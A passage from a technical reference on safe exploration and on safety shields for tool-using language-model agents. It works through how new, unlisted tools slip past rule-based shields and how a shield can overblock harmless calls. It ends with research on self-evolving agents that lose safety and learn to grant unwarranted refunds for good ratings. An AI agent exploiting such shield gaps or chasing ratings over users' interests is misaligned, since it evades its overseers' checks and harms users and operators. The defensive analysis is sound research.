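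Chandak and colleagues tested LAICA on a maze with 256 possible moves and on two recommendation tasks, one with 1,498 tutorials and one with 1,843 software tools. They built the simulated users for the recommendation tasks from logs of real clicks. In each test, the agent started with a fifth of the actions and received the rest in four batches. One version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both an agent that started afresh after each batch and an agent that added new parameters to its old strategy.

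These theorems concern reward, and nothing in the algorithm prevents harmful actions. LAICA also learns an action's position from the transitions the action causes, so the agent must try a new action before it knows where it belongs. A bad first attempt at recommending a film does little harm. The researchers do not expect their method to work well for new actions unrelated to earlier ones.

### What a safe version would need

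A safe version would have to estimate a new action's position before its first use, and know how wrong the estimate could be. SafeOpt's rule would then become

l(a′) − L · (d̂(a, a′) + η) ≥ h

where d̂ is the estimated distance and η is its largest possible error. (The calculations here are original to this reference.) With the earlier numbers, an error of up to 0.2 reduces the certified radius from 0.6 to 0.4, and an error of more than 0.6 leaves nothing to certify. The estimate could come from a tool's description, its source code or a trial in a mock environment, but as Ravindran and Deochake found, each of these can mislead, and none came with a proven limit on its error.

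The smoothness assumption of Chandak and colleagues does imply something about safety. If p(a) is the probability that action *a* leads directly to a bad state, then

p(a) ≤ p(a′) + ½ρ‖e − e′‖<sub>1</sub>

Suppose an old action has a 1% chance of causing a crash, ρ is 1, and the new action is 0.04 away. The new action's crash risk is then at most 3%, which a probabilistic shield could compare with its threshold. An absolute shield could not use this result, because one action may have a small chance of an outcome that the other never has, however close the two actions are. The designers would also need to know ρ, while the original theorems only require that it exists.

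A brief literature search found no published algorithm that combines a growing set of actions with a safety guarantee of this kind. The closest work it found, *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), describes a recommendation system that uses one method for new actions and a separate one for "safe deployment", which means never introducing a strategy that performs worse than the old one.

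The second method estimates how a new strategy would perform from records of the old one. It weights each recorded choice by the ratio

π<sub>new</sub>(a|s) / π<sub>old</sub>(a|s)

If the new strategy takes an action twice as often as the old one did, this test counts the results of that action double. The old strategy never took a newly added action, so the records contain no results to weight, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Someone would have to run the new action and record what happened before using this test on it.

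## Can new actions be discovered without risking irreversible harm?

The first use of a new action can do irreversible damage, but finding out that the action exists is often harmless. A robot can discover a movement in simulation, and a software agent can learn about a command from a manual. The theory of discovery concerns how long an agent must search before it has probably found every action, and a separate theory concerns how an agent can learn when some mistakes are permanent.

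### Searching for actions that nobody has listed

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to agents that know they have not discovered all their actions, such as a person playing a video game without reading the instructions. The model adds an action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged and sometimes reveals a new action. The discovery probability D(j, t) is the chance that attempt *t* in a state reveals a new action if *j* actions are still hidden and all earlier attempts there have failed.

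How D changes over time depends on the search. It rises when someone feels for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves less surface to check. It falls when a mathematician looks for a proof, because each failure makes her doubt more that one exists. It stays constant when an agent tests random candidates from a finite set.

Suppose one action is hidden and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The chance that attempt *t* fails is then

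1 − 1/(t + 1)<sup>2</sup> = t/(t + 1) × (t + 2)/(t + 1)

Multiplying these chances for all attempts up to *t* cancels almost every factor and leaves (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), the probability that the action is still hidden. This probability is about 55% after 10 attempts and never falls below one half. The table compares this search with two others.

| Attempts | Still hidden if D = 1/(t + 1)<sup>2</sup> | Still hidden if D = 1/(t + 1) | Still hidden if D is always 1% |
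|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 36.6% |
| 459 | 50.1% | 0.2% | 0.99% |
| No limit | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The difference comes from the sum of the discovery probabilities, D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + ..., which stays below 1 in the first search and grows without limit in the other two. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum is finite and no single D(1, t) equals 1, no algorithm can guarantee a reward close to the best possible. This holds even if the agent knows every state, the number of actions, the effects of the actions it has found and the highest possible reward. The theorem assumes that there are at least two states, that at least one action is hidden and that the highest possible reward exceeds what the known actions can earn. With only one state, the sum must use D(j, t), where *j* is the number of hidden actions.

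Halpern and colleagues' algorithm URMAX learns a near-optimal strategy with any desired probability below 1 if the sum of D(1, t) is infinite. In each state it repeats "explore" until the sum reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Learning takes polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, but exponential time if it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm. When discovery is that slow, they advise robot designers to have engineers create the actions by hand.

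### What an empty search proves

A designer who wants to list an agent's actions before deployment faces a similar search. The theorem concerns reward, so applying it to such a list is an inference, but the probabilities in the table do not depend on reward. If the sum of the discovery probabilities is finite, the list may be incomplete however long the search lasts. If the sum is infinite, the designer can make the risk of a gap as small as necessary, but has to know something about D to decide when to stop. After 100 failed attempts, the designer's records look the same in all three searches, but the chance that a hidden action remains undiscovered is 1% in one, 37% in another and 50% in the third.

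Engineers can estimate D if the set of possible actions is finite and they understand it. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a helicopter's controls, which engineers can divide into a finite number of settings and test at random. The scripts that a software agent might write do not form a finite set.

Knowing an upper limit on the number of hidden actions can also help. In another of their examples, hidden actions become harder to find as their number grows, with D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). The chance of finding none in *t* attempts is then j/(t + j). If the designer knows that at most 20 actions are hidden, 1,980 attempts reduce this chance to 1% or less. Without a limit, finding none proves very little, because if there were nine times as many hidden actions as attempts, the chance of finding none would be 90%.

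Even a complete list covers only the actions that existed during the search.

### From finding to trying

URMAX also has to learn what each discovered action does by trying it. It treats an unfamiliar action as earning the highest possible reward until it has tried that action at least (4NTR<sub>max</sub>/ε)<sup>3</sup> times in the same state. Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps a good strategy needs to reach its usual average reward, R<sub>max</sub> is the highest reward, and ε is the accepted shortfall. With N = 10, T = 10, R<sub>max</sub> = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 64 billion trials. This is a worst-case figure, but even far fewer trials would be unsafe if a single one could destroy the robot.

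In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) exclude irreversibly harmful actions by definition. They search only for "useful" actions, which change the robot's state without destroying the robot or leaving it uncontrollable. The robot becomes aware of such an action when engineers program it or the robot simulates it. They applied the approach to a humanoid robot, which learned to walk forwards and backwards with several gaits. Because the dangerous first trial takes place in the simulator, the method's safety depends on the simulator's accuracy.

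Searching for actions can also have side effects. A software agent may have to send requests to an undocumented web service to learn what it does, and one of those requests might place an order or delete a record. The "explore" action in the model never has such side effects.

### Traps and the way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most exploration algorithms assume there are no traps, which are sets of states that the agent can enter but not leave. Under this assumption, called ergodicity, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake and explore simply by favouring whatever it has tried least. The assumption fails for a helicopter, because one that learns to fly this way will crash and cannot repair itself.

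Without the assumption, experience alone is not enough. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that tries one risks getting low reward forever, but if it avoids both, it may miss the high reward.

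Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore only if it can probably return to its starting state. Its operators may recall it at a random time, and a return strategy must then succeed with at least a chosen probability. The existence of a route back in every plausible model is not enough, because the agent may not know which route to take. For example, the route may lead through one place in half of the models and through another in the rest.

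They also show that a list of safe actions cannot express this requirement. In their example, one strategy meets an 80% safety level and another is certain to end in a trap, yet both include the same action in the same state, because the danger depends on how often the agent takes a later risk. A probabilistic shield has the same problem when small risks add up.

Deciding whether any strategy meets the requirement is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check by solving two ordinary planning problems, one for the way back and one for the exploration. In their experiments, which included simulated Martian terrain, this method explored better than classical exploration methods, which can get stuck. But the agent must be able to learn about an action before taking it, so its model has to link the unknown parts of the environment to the parts it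 has seen. Turchetta and colleagues make that link by assuming smoothness, which may not hold for a new kind of tool.

A person can undo some mistakes that an agent cannot. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off a table cannot retrieve it, but a person can put it back. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) describe an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states the agent cannot get out of by itself, and asks for help if it enters one. In a set of simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. However, the agent asks for help only after it has entered such a state, which is too late if nobody can repair the damage.

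### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that a common goal for learning agents, strong asymptotic optimality, conflicts with safety. An agent meets this goal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, its performance converges with probability 1 to the best achievable from its current position. The standard is lenient because an agent caught in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

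The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which says that in the agent's true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, since that would mean near-maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some computable plan, started in a recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often, would cause it within a fixed number of steps with at least a fixed probability.

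If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this inability incapacitation. They prove a similar result for agents whose performance is optimal only on average over time. For those agents, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible from any situation that recurs with a positive long-run frequency.

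The proof starts with an agent that has carried out some plan five times and never does so again. Another environment would have produced exactly the same experience but gives maximal reward forever after a sixth attempt. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, and it cannot tell the two apart without trying the plan again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent repeats the plan infinitely often. If each attempt causes a disaster with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding disaster through *m* attempts is at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which shrinks to zero as *m* grows. With ε = 1%, that chance is below 1% after 459 attempts.

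The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it does not cover agents that do not aim to be optimal in every environment. One such agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. It may stop exploring if it decides that further exploration is not worth the risk.

The theorem also has a consequence for shields, though this is an inference that does not appear in the paper. The event can be anything, such as the loss of a database. A working shield makes that event inaccessible, so the theorem holds without any harm. If the shield permits an unlisted action that can destroy the database, and the opportunity keeps recurring, an agent of this kind will eventually destroy it, even without hostile intent, because it tries everything that remains possible.

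Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative called Mentee, an idealised agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. They assume that Mentee assigns some initial probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true strategy, and that rewards in the distant future count for little.

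Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The proof does not cover Mentee's safety when it acts on its own, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong generalisation could still lead it into disaster.

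### A bound on harm with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove a limit on the harm itself. At each step the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Let μ<sub>t</sub>(x, y) be the probability that action *y* in situation *x* avoids catastrophe at step *t*. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities, and the agent's extra harm is

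R<sub>T</sub> = Π<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, π<sup>m</sup>(x<sub>t</sub>)) − Π<sub>t</sub> μ<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>)

where π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's strategy and y<sub>t</sub> is the action the agent takes. The agent never observes μ, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened, not how likely it was.

The result requires that

- the set of actions is finite, and the mentor follows one fixed strategy and answers every question
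- advice carries over to similar situations: using the mentor's action for x′ in situation *x* lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them
- the agent can measure how far its situation is from those it has asked about
- the agent knows a class of strategies that contains the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes.

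The smoothness here applies to situations, whereas in SafeOpt it applied to actions. The agent does not need to know L.

Without the last condition, safe learning is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the range of situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice about one. Suppose, using numbers chosen for this report, that there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It gets no advice about at least 90% of the sections, where it guesses wrong about half the time, or 450,000 times in all. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 0.0025%, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would have been certain to survive.

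When all four conditions hold, a fairly simple algorithm works. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate strategies and updates the weights when the mentor answers a question. One candidate proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the mentor has demonstrated it in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits the harm from each one. As the planned run gets longer, the total extra harm and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

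The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with permanent traps, infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the reward from two separate runs with the same start, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the agent falls into a trap early, all the reward it then misses counts as loss. The average loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer. According to Plaut and colleagues, no earlier result gave this guarantee for such environments.

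The guarantee improves very slowly when describing a situation takes many numbers. With *n* numbers, the main factor in the bounds on both the share of questions and the extra harm is T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>. The table lists this factor without the bounds' constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Run of a million steps | Run of a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
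| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

The bound on harm also includes a factor of log T. With ten numbers, this factor pushes the bound above 1 even for a trillion steps. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound then rules out nothing. Plaut and colleagues state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It takes a lot of computation and needs a perfect test of whether a situation is unfamiliar, and building such a test remains an unsolved problem. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

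### When the set of actions grows

The theorems hold for any finite number of actions, but the number must stay fixed. With more than two actions, the agent runs one copy of the learner per action to predict whether the mentor would take it. The bounds on harm and questions add up over the copies, so they grow with the number of actions, but the guarantee still holds.

The algorithm suggests that the agent would treat an action that arrives during a run as denied by default, asking the mentor before using it anywhere, because the agent acts alone only if the mentor has already demonstrated the proposed action in a similar situation. By the same inference, if the mentor never uses the new action and its arrival changes nothing else, the old guarantee still holds, but the agent gains nothing from the action.

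If the mentor starts to use the new action, the mentor's strategy changes and the proof no longer applies. Earlier demonstrations may also mislead the agent, because the mentor might now choose differently in the same situations. The agent can restart its learning each time an action is added, with a new class of strategies that includes that action. The extra harm in each period between additions then has its own bound, and the total is at most the sum of these bounds.

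Short stretches have weaker bounds, so frequent additions use up the guarantee. With *m* equal stretches in a run of T steps, the main factor in the total becomes

m × (T/m)<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>

When one number describes the situation and the run lasts a million steps, this is 3.2% with one stretch, 24% with five and about 100% with 16. An agent that writes a new tool for every task would exceed this limit almost immediately.

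The mentor must also know how to use the new action safely. Cohen and colleagues note that people may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they couldn't recognise the danger. A mentor who demonstrates actions can therefore be safer than one who only approves or rejects the agent's proposals. But if the agent has just written a new script, the mentor has no more experience with it than the agent does, so someone has to run it for the first time unless the mentor leaves it unused.

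## How do shields for tool-using language-model agents handle new tools?

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call containing the tool's name and arguments, such as a destination and a date. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. A shield for such an agent is part of this software and checks each call before the tool runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) connects its shield to the agent at three points: before a tool runs, after it returns a result, and when the agent declares its task finished.

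A shield's assumptions are harder to meet with tool-using language-model agents than in a grid world. A tool's argument can be any string of text, so nobody can list every possible action. The rules often come from manuals for human staff. Task descriptions and many results are ordinary prose, so labelling them requires interpretation. Developers can also give the agent a new tool by adding a description of it, without changing the shield.

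### From a manual to a game

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, compute a shield for procedures such as booking a business trip. Their example has three rules:

- Check the distance before any booking.
- Do not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km.
- Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

The agent must also complete the booking it was asked for. MENTOR expresses the requirements about the order of events in LTL. For a trip from *x* to *y*, they are:

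| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Distance check first | ¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y) |
| No short flights | G (distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y)) |
| Complete the booking | F (booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y)) |

The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The statements ending in "ok" are true only if the booking succeeds, so a failed attempt does not fulfil the duty.

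The duty to complete the booking is a liveness property, but every run in MENTOR ends when the agent makes a special call, *done*. The shield can therefore enforce the duty by blocking *done* until a booking has succeeded.

The business-class rule concerns an argument of a call, and plain LTL statements cannot cover every value an argument might take. MENTOR therefore writes this rule as a separate constraint:

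a[class] = business → business_allowed(h, x, y)

Here a[class] is the class in the proposed call, and business_allowed is true if the history *h* shows that there is an urgent reason and that no economy seat is available. An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, can use the constraint to suggest a permitted value, in this case "economy".

Three language-model agents translate the manual into these formal rules. A translator writes the rules, while an evaluator invents test traces from the manual and marks each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these marks with the rules' verdicts. When a mark and a verdict differ, the translator revises the rules or disputes the mark, and an orchestrator consults the manual to settle any remaining disagreement.

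As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement on the test traces does not prove that the formal rules match the manual. Suppose the manual forbids flights under 500 km, and the translator and the evaluator both misread this as "500 km or less". The formal rules could pass every test, yet the shield would forbid a 500 km flight that the manual permits. The tests also cannot cover a tool that did not exist when the evaluator wrote them.

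MENTOR then turns the LTL rules into a game. The agent picks a tool, and the environment picks the result, such as whether the distance is short or whether a booking succeeds. Each position in the game records the requirements that still apply. The computation produces a "strategy template", which marks some calls at each position as unsafe and others as progressing. An unsafe call breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable, and a progressing call helps to fulfil an open duty. For the travel rules, the main positions are:

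| Position | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | Book train, book flight, *done* | Check distance |
| Under 500 km | Book flight, *done* | Book train |
| 500 km or more | *done* | Book train, book flight |
| 500 km or more, booking confirmed | None | *done* |

The agent may make any call that is not unsafe, even one that achieves nothing, such as checking the same distance twice.

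### One booking under the shield

Suppose an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason. Before the agent's first tool call, another language model, the labeller, converts the request into a structured record of the two cities, the class and the lack of an urgent reason. During the run, the labeller also gives each prose result a label from a short list. The rest of the checking is deterministic.

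| Step | Agent's call | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| 2 | Book a flight | Blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Permits it; the result is 700 km |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocks it and suggests economy class |
| 5 | Book an economy flight | Permits it; the booking succeeds |

The agent can now call *done*.

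One of the two ways MENTOR can deliver its verdicts is the prompt shield, which adds them to the text that the agent reads after a call. If the shield has blocked the call, it quotes the relevant rule and suggests another call. If it has permitted the call but the agent still has a duty to fulfil, it adds a reminder. The prompt shield works with any model, but a weak model may ignore the advice.

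The token shield also changes how the model writes its next call. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The token shield replaces the probability p(τ) of token τ with

- 0, if the token can lead only to unsafe calls
- p(τ) + ηb, if the token continues a progressing call
- p(τ), in all other cases

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant η sets the strength of the boost, and the counter *b* starts at 1 and rises each time the agent fails to make the progressing call.

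For example, suppose that each tool name is a single token, the distance is still unknown, and the model assigns 70% to booking a flight, 20% to looking up the weather and 10% to checking the distance. (These percentages were made up for this reference.) With η = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the three values become 0, 0.2 and 0.6, which rescale to 0%, 25% and 75%. If the agent looks up the weather anyway, *b* rises to 2, and the chance that it checks the distance next is about 85%.

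The token shield needs the model's probabilities, which commercial providers may not offer. It also treats each argument separately, so the agent can still write a forbidden combination of arguments. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again before running it.

### How often the shielded agents complied

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on the benchmarks MANTRA (four domains), AgentOrca (two) and SOP-Bench (two). The tasks included retail orders, airline bookings, banking and healthcare. On MANTRA, they also tested three other safeguards: AgentSpec, which checks fixed rules; Progent, in which a language model rewrites the rules during a run; and DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call.

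The table gives the share of runs on MANTRA that completed the task and followed the manual. Each figure is an unweighted average over four open-weight models and four domains, calculated from the researchers' results.

| Safeguard | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% |
| Progent | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 51% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 63% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 65% |

AgentSpec did better than MENTOR in some domains with the model Qwen3.6. It scored 84% in computer operations, against 79% for MENTOR's prompt shield, and was slightly ahead in retail.

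The main measure was a stricter one, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. The prompt shield raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini in the airline domain, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in retail. The largest gains were on AgentOrca, where the small model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% in banking and from 0% to 85% in healthcare.

Much of the advantage comes from the advice. In one MANTRA task, AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five runs the agent booked nothing. In another task, DynaGuard misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups.

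Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results because its scoring ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake domain, a registration tool returns the correct answer whatever inputs it receives. Among one unshielded model's runs that were scored as successful, 68% had registered a patient with details that contradicted earlier look-ups, compared with none when the prompt shield was used.

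Even with MENTOR, about a third of the MANTRA runs failed. The shield lets no forbidden call through if the formal rules and labels are correct, so the failures would have to come from wrong rules, wrong labels or unfinished tasks. On MANTRA, the shield stops blocking *done* after 25 calls, so it does not guarantee that the agent fulfils its duties.

The labeller can matter as much as the rules. In one MANTRA domain, an agent using Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on only 2% to 7% when untrained open-weight models did. Without a shield, the same agent succeeded on 33% of tasks under a stricter measure that required success in all five runs, so a shield with bad labels can be worse than no shield. In the retail domain, the choice of labeller made little difference.

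### A package that includes a flight

Suppose the travel company adds a tool called "book package", which reserves a flight and a hotel together, and the developers do not rebuild the shield. Anand and colleagues report no experiment in which an agent gains a tool, but their definitions suggest what would happen.

In MENTOR, each elementary statement refers to a named tool and a condition on the call. The statement booked_flight(x, y), for example, refers to the tool *book_flight*. If a call matches no statement, it adds an empty set of labels to the trace, which cannot break a rule that only lists what is forbidden. A request for a 350 km trip could therefore go as follows:

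| Step | Agent's call | Labels in the trace | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book package | None | Permits it, because no rule mentions it |
| 2 | *done* | None | Blocks it, because the booking duty is open |
| 3 | Check distance | checked_distance, distance_small | Permits it |
| 4 | Book train | booked_train, booked_train_ok | Permits it |
| 5 | *done* | None | Permits it |

The traveller now has a forbidden flight and an unnecessary train ticket, yet the trace satisfies every formula. Neither the distance check nor the ban on short flights was applied to the package. The package could also include a business-class seat, because the seat-class constraint applies only to calls labelled booked_flight. The missing label causes the opposite mistake in the booking duty, where the shield does not count the package as transport the traveller already has.

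Default deny would prevent the forbidden flight, but it would also block packages for longer trips, which the manual permits.

To classify the tool properly, the developers must add a statement such as packaged_flight(x, y) and specify how to read the route from the call. They must then include the new statement in the formulas:

G (distance_small(x, y) → G ¬(booked_flight(x, y) ∨ packaged_flight(x, y)))

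The distance check, the booking duty and the seat constraint need similar changes, after which MENTOR has to compute the game again.

Even this may not be enough if the call contains only a package number and the flight first appears in the confirmation. MENTOR distinguishes between statements it can evaluate using the proposed call alone and statements that also need the call's result. If packaged_flight needs the result, the shield can't detect the flight until after the agent has booked it. The developers would have to require the agent to look up the package's contents first, and then check the booking against them.

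### Rules for events, weighted rules and simulations

AgentSpec would have a similar problem with the package. Each of its rules has a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a bank transfer triggers a check on whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the rule asks the user for confirmation. Other responses stop the agent, run a chosen action or ask a language model to reconsider.

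In AgentSpec, a rule triggered by *book_flight* does not apply to *book_package*. A rule can instead use a general trigger that covers every action. Such a rule would run on *book_package*, but its check would still have to detect that the package includes a flight.

One rule for a household robot covers new objects but not new actions. When the robot tries to pour something, the rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule protects a new laptop, which is not on the list, but it does not apply if the robot gains a "spray" action, because only pouring triggers it.

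Wang and colleagues tested the robot on ten categories of hazardous tasks. Without AgentSpec, the robot completed between 0% and 79% of them, depending on the category. With hand-written rules, it completed none of them, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers also had OpenAI's model o1 write the rules. For programming agents, o1's rules caught 87% of risky programs, but some recognised only the files named in the examples. For the robot, one rule banned all pouring. A language model can therefore speed up writing rules for a new tool, but the rules may be too narrow or too broad.

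Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use a language model to extract LTL rules from policy documents and group them by action. When the agent proposes an action, the shield finds the relevant rules and uses software tools to determine which statements in them are true. Each rule *r* has a learned weight θ<sub>r</sub> instead of absolute force. The shield assigns the action a probability proportional to

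exp(Σ<sub>r</sub> θ<sub>r</sub> · 1[r holds])

where 1[r holds] is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise. It calculates the same quantity for not taking the action, and permits the action if the first probability minus the second is at least a chosen threshold ε.

Suppose the only relevant rule forbids deleting data without authorisation and has a weight of 2. (This example is original to this reference.) If the agent lacks authorisation, only deleting the data breaks the rule. The quantities are exp(0) = 1 for deleting and exp(2) ≈ 7.4 for not deleting, which give probabilities of 12% and 88%. The difference is −76 percentage points, so with ε = 0 the shield blocks the deletion. If the agent has authorisation, the rule holds either way, the difference is 0, and the shield permits the deletion.

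If a new action has no rules, both sums are empty and the difference is again 0. If the software treats the missing rules as an empty group, it gives the new action the same score as an action that has passed every check. A strictly positive threshold would block the new action, but also the authorised deletion. Developers would therefore need to write rules for the new action and learn their weights from examples.

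Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent with a web agent on six websites. The shield raised the share of completed tasks that complied with every policy from 23–68%, depending on the site, to 51–81%. With the shield, 19–49% of completed tasks still broke at least one policy.

Another approach is to judge a call by its effects rather than its name. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) runs each proposed call on a copy of a simulator before deciding whether to permit it. Its main example is an electricity grid with overloaded lines, which is already in violation when the agent starts. A shield that permits only actions leading straight to a safe state would block any repair that takes several steps.

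SiLR permits a call if it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload much worse. If σ<sub>i</sub> is the overload on line *i* before the call and σ′<sub>i</sub> the overload afterwards, the second condition is

σ′<sub>i</sub> ≤ max(1.05 σ<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>i</sub> + 0.001)

SiLR checks each line separately, so it can reject harmful changes that a total score would allow. If two overloads change from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but SiLR rejects the change because one line is in much greater danger. However, its 5% tolerance can compound, so an overload could grow by about 48% over the eight steps of an episode.

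In 24 grid scenarios with five runs each, the agent removed every overload in all 120 runs with SiLR, in 96 with the best shield based on a total score, and in none with a shield that required immediate safety. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues listed 42,410 unsafe actions in states with both voltage and line problems. SiLR permitted none of them, while shields based on a single score permitted 41% to 54%.

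A simulator that covered the new travel tool would reveal the flight in the package, and the shield could check the resulting booking against the existing rule. But someone must first add the tool to the simulator correctly. Zhou and colleagues limit their method to tools whose calls a simulator can reproduce deterministically. Such simulation is realistic for a power grid, where operators already run these calculations, but much harder for a tool that emails a stranger.

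The table compares the four systems, but the measurements come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank them. The entries on new tools are inferences from each system's design, because the experiments described here kept the tools fixed.

| | MENTOR | AgentSpec | ShieldAgent | SiLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Language models, from a manual | People or a language model | A language model, from policy documents | Engineers, as limits on the simulated system |
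| What the shield checks | Order of calls, arguments and open duties | A condition when a chosen event occurs | Weighted rules for the proposed action | The simulated result of the call |
| Measured violations | Counted together with unfinished tasks: 35% of runs (54% without) | 0% of hazardous household tasks completed (0–79% without) | 19–49% of completed tasks broke a rule (32–77% without) | 0 of 42,410 unsafe actions permitted |
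| Task success | 65% of runs completed and compliant (46% without) | 54% of safe household tasks (59% without) | Results cover completed tasks only | 120 of 120 grid repairs |
| Work for a new tool | New statements, formulas and constraints, then a new game | New triggers or checks | New rules and trained weights | A correct simulation; the limits can stay |

### Agents that change themselves

In these experiments, people choose the agent's tools. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents that change their own models, memories, tools or workflows. They found new risks in all four cases, even when nobody was trying to corrupt the agent.

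Three of these changes mainly produce new strategies. All the models that trained on tasks they had created themselves became less safe on standard tests, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

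Changes to memory and workflow had large effects even when the model stayed the same. In one test by Shao and colleagues, a programming agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. In another, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow for programming tasks. The researchers then gave both agents requests for harmful code.

| What changed | Requests refused before | Requests refused after |
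|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The new workflow could produce harmful answers even though it looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, and the last step tended to select the most detailed one, which was sometimes the most harmful.

A bad habit can also appear suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 it was far less safe. In 40 other cases, researchers wrote the agents' memories by hand. With these memories, agents put past ratings ahead of the interests of users or the company 71.8% of the time on average; without them, they never did. Telling agents to treat the memories as references instead of rules reduced the rate to 51.4%.

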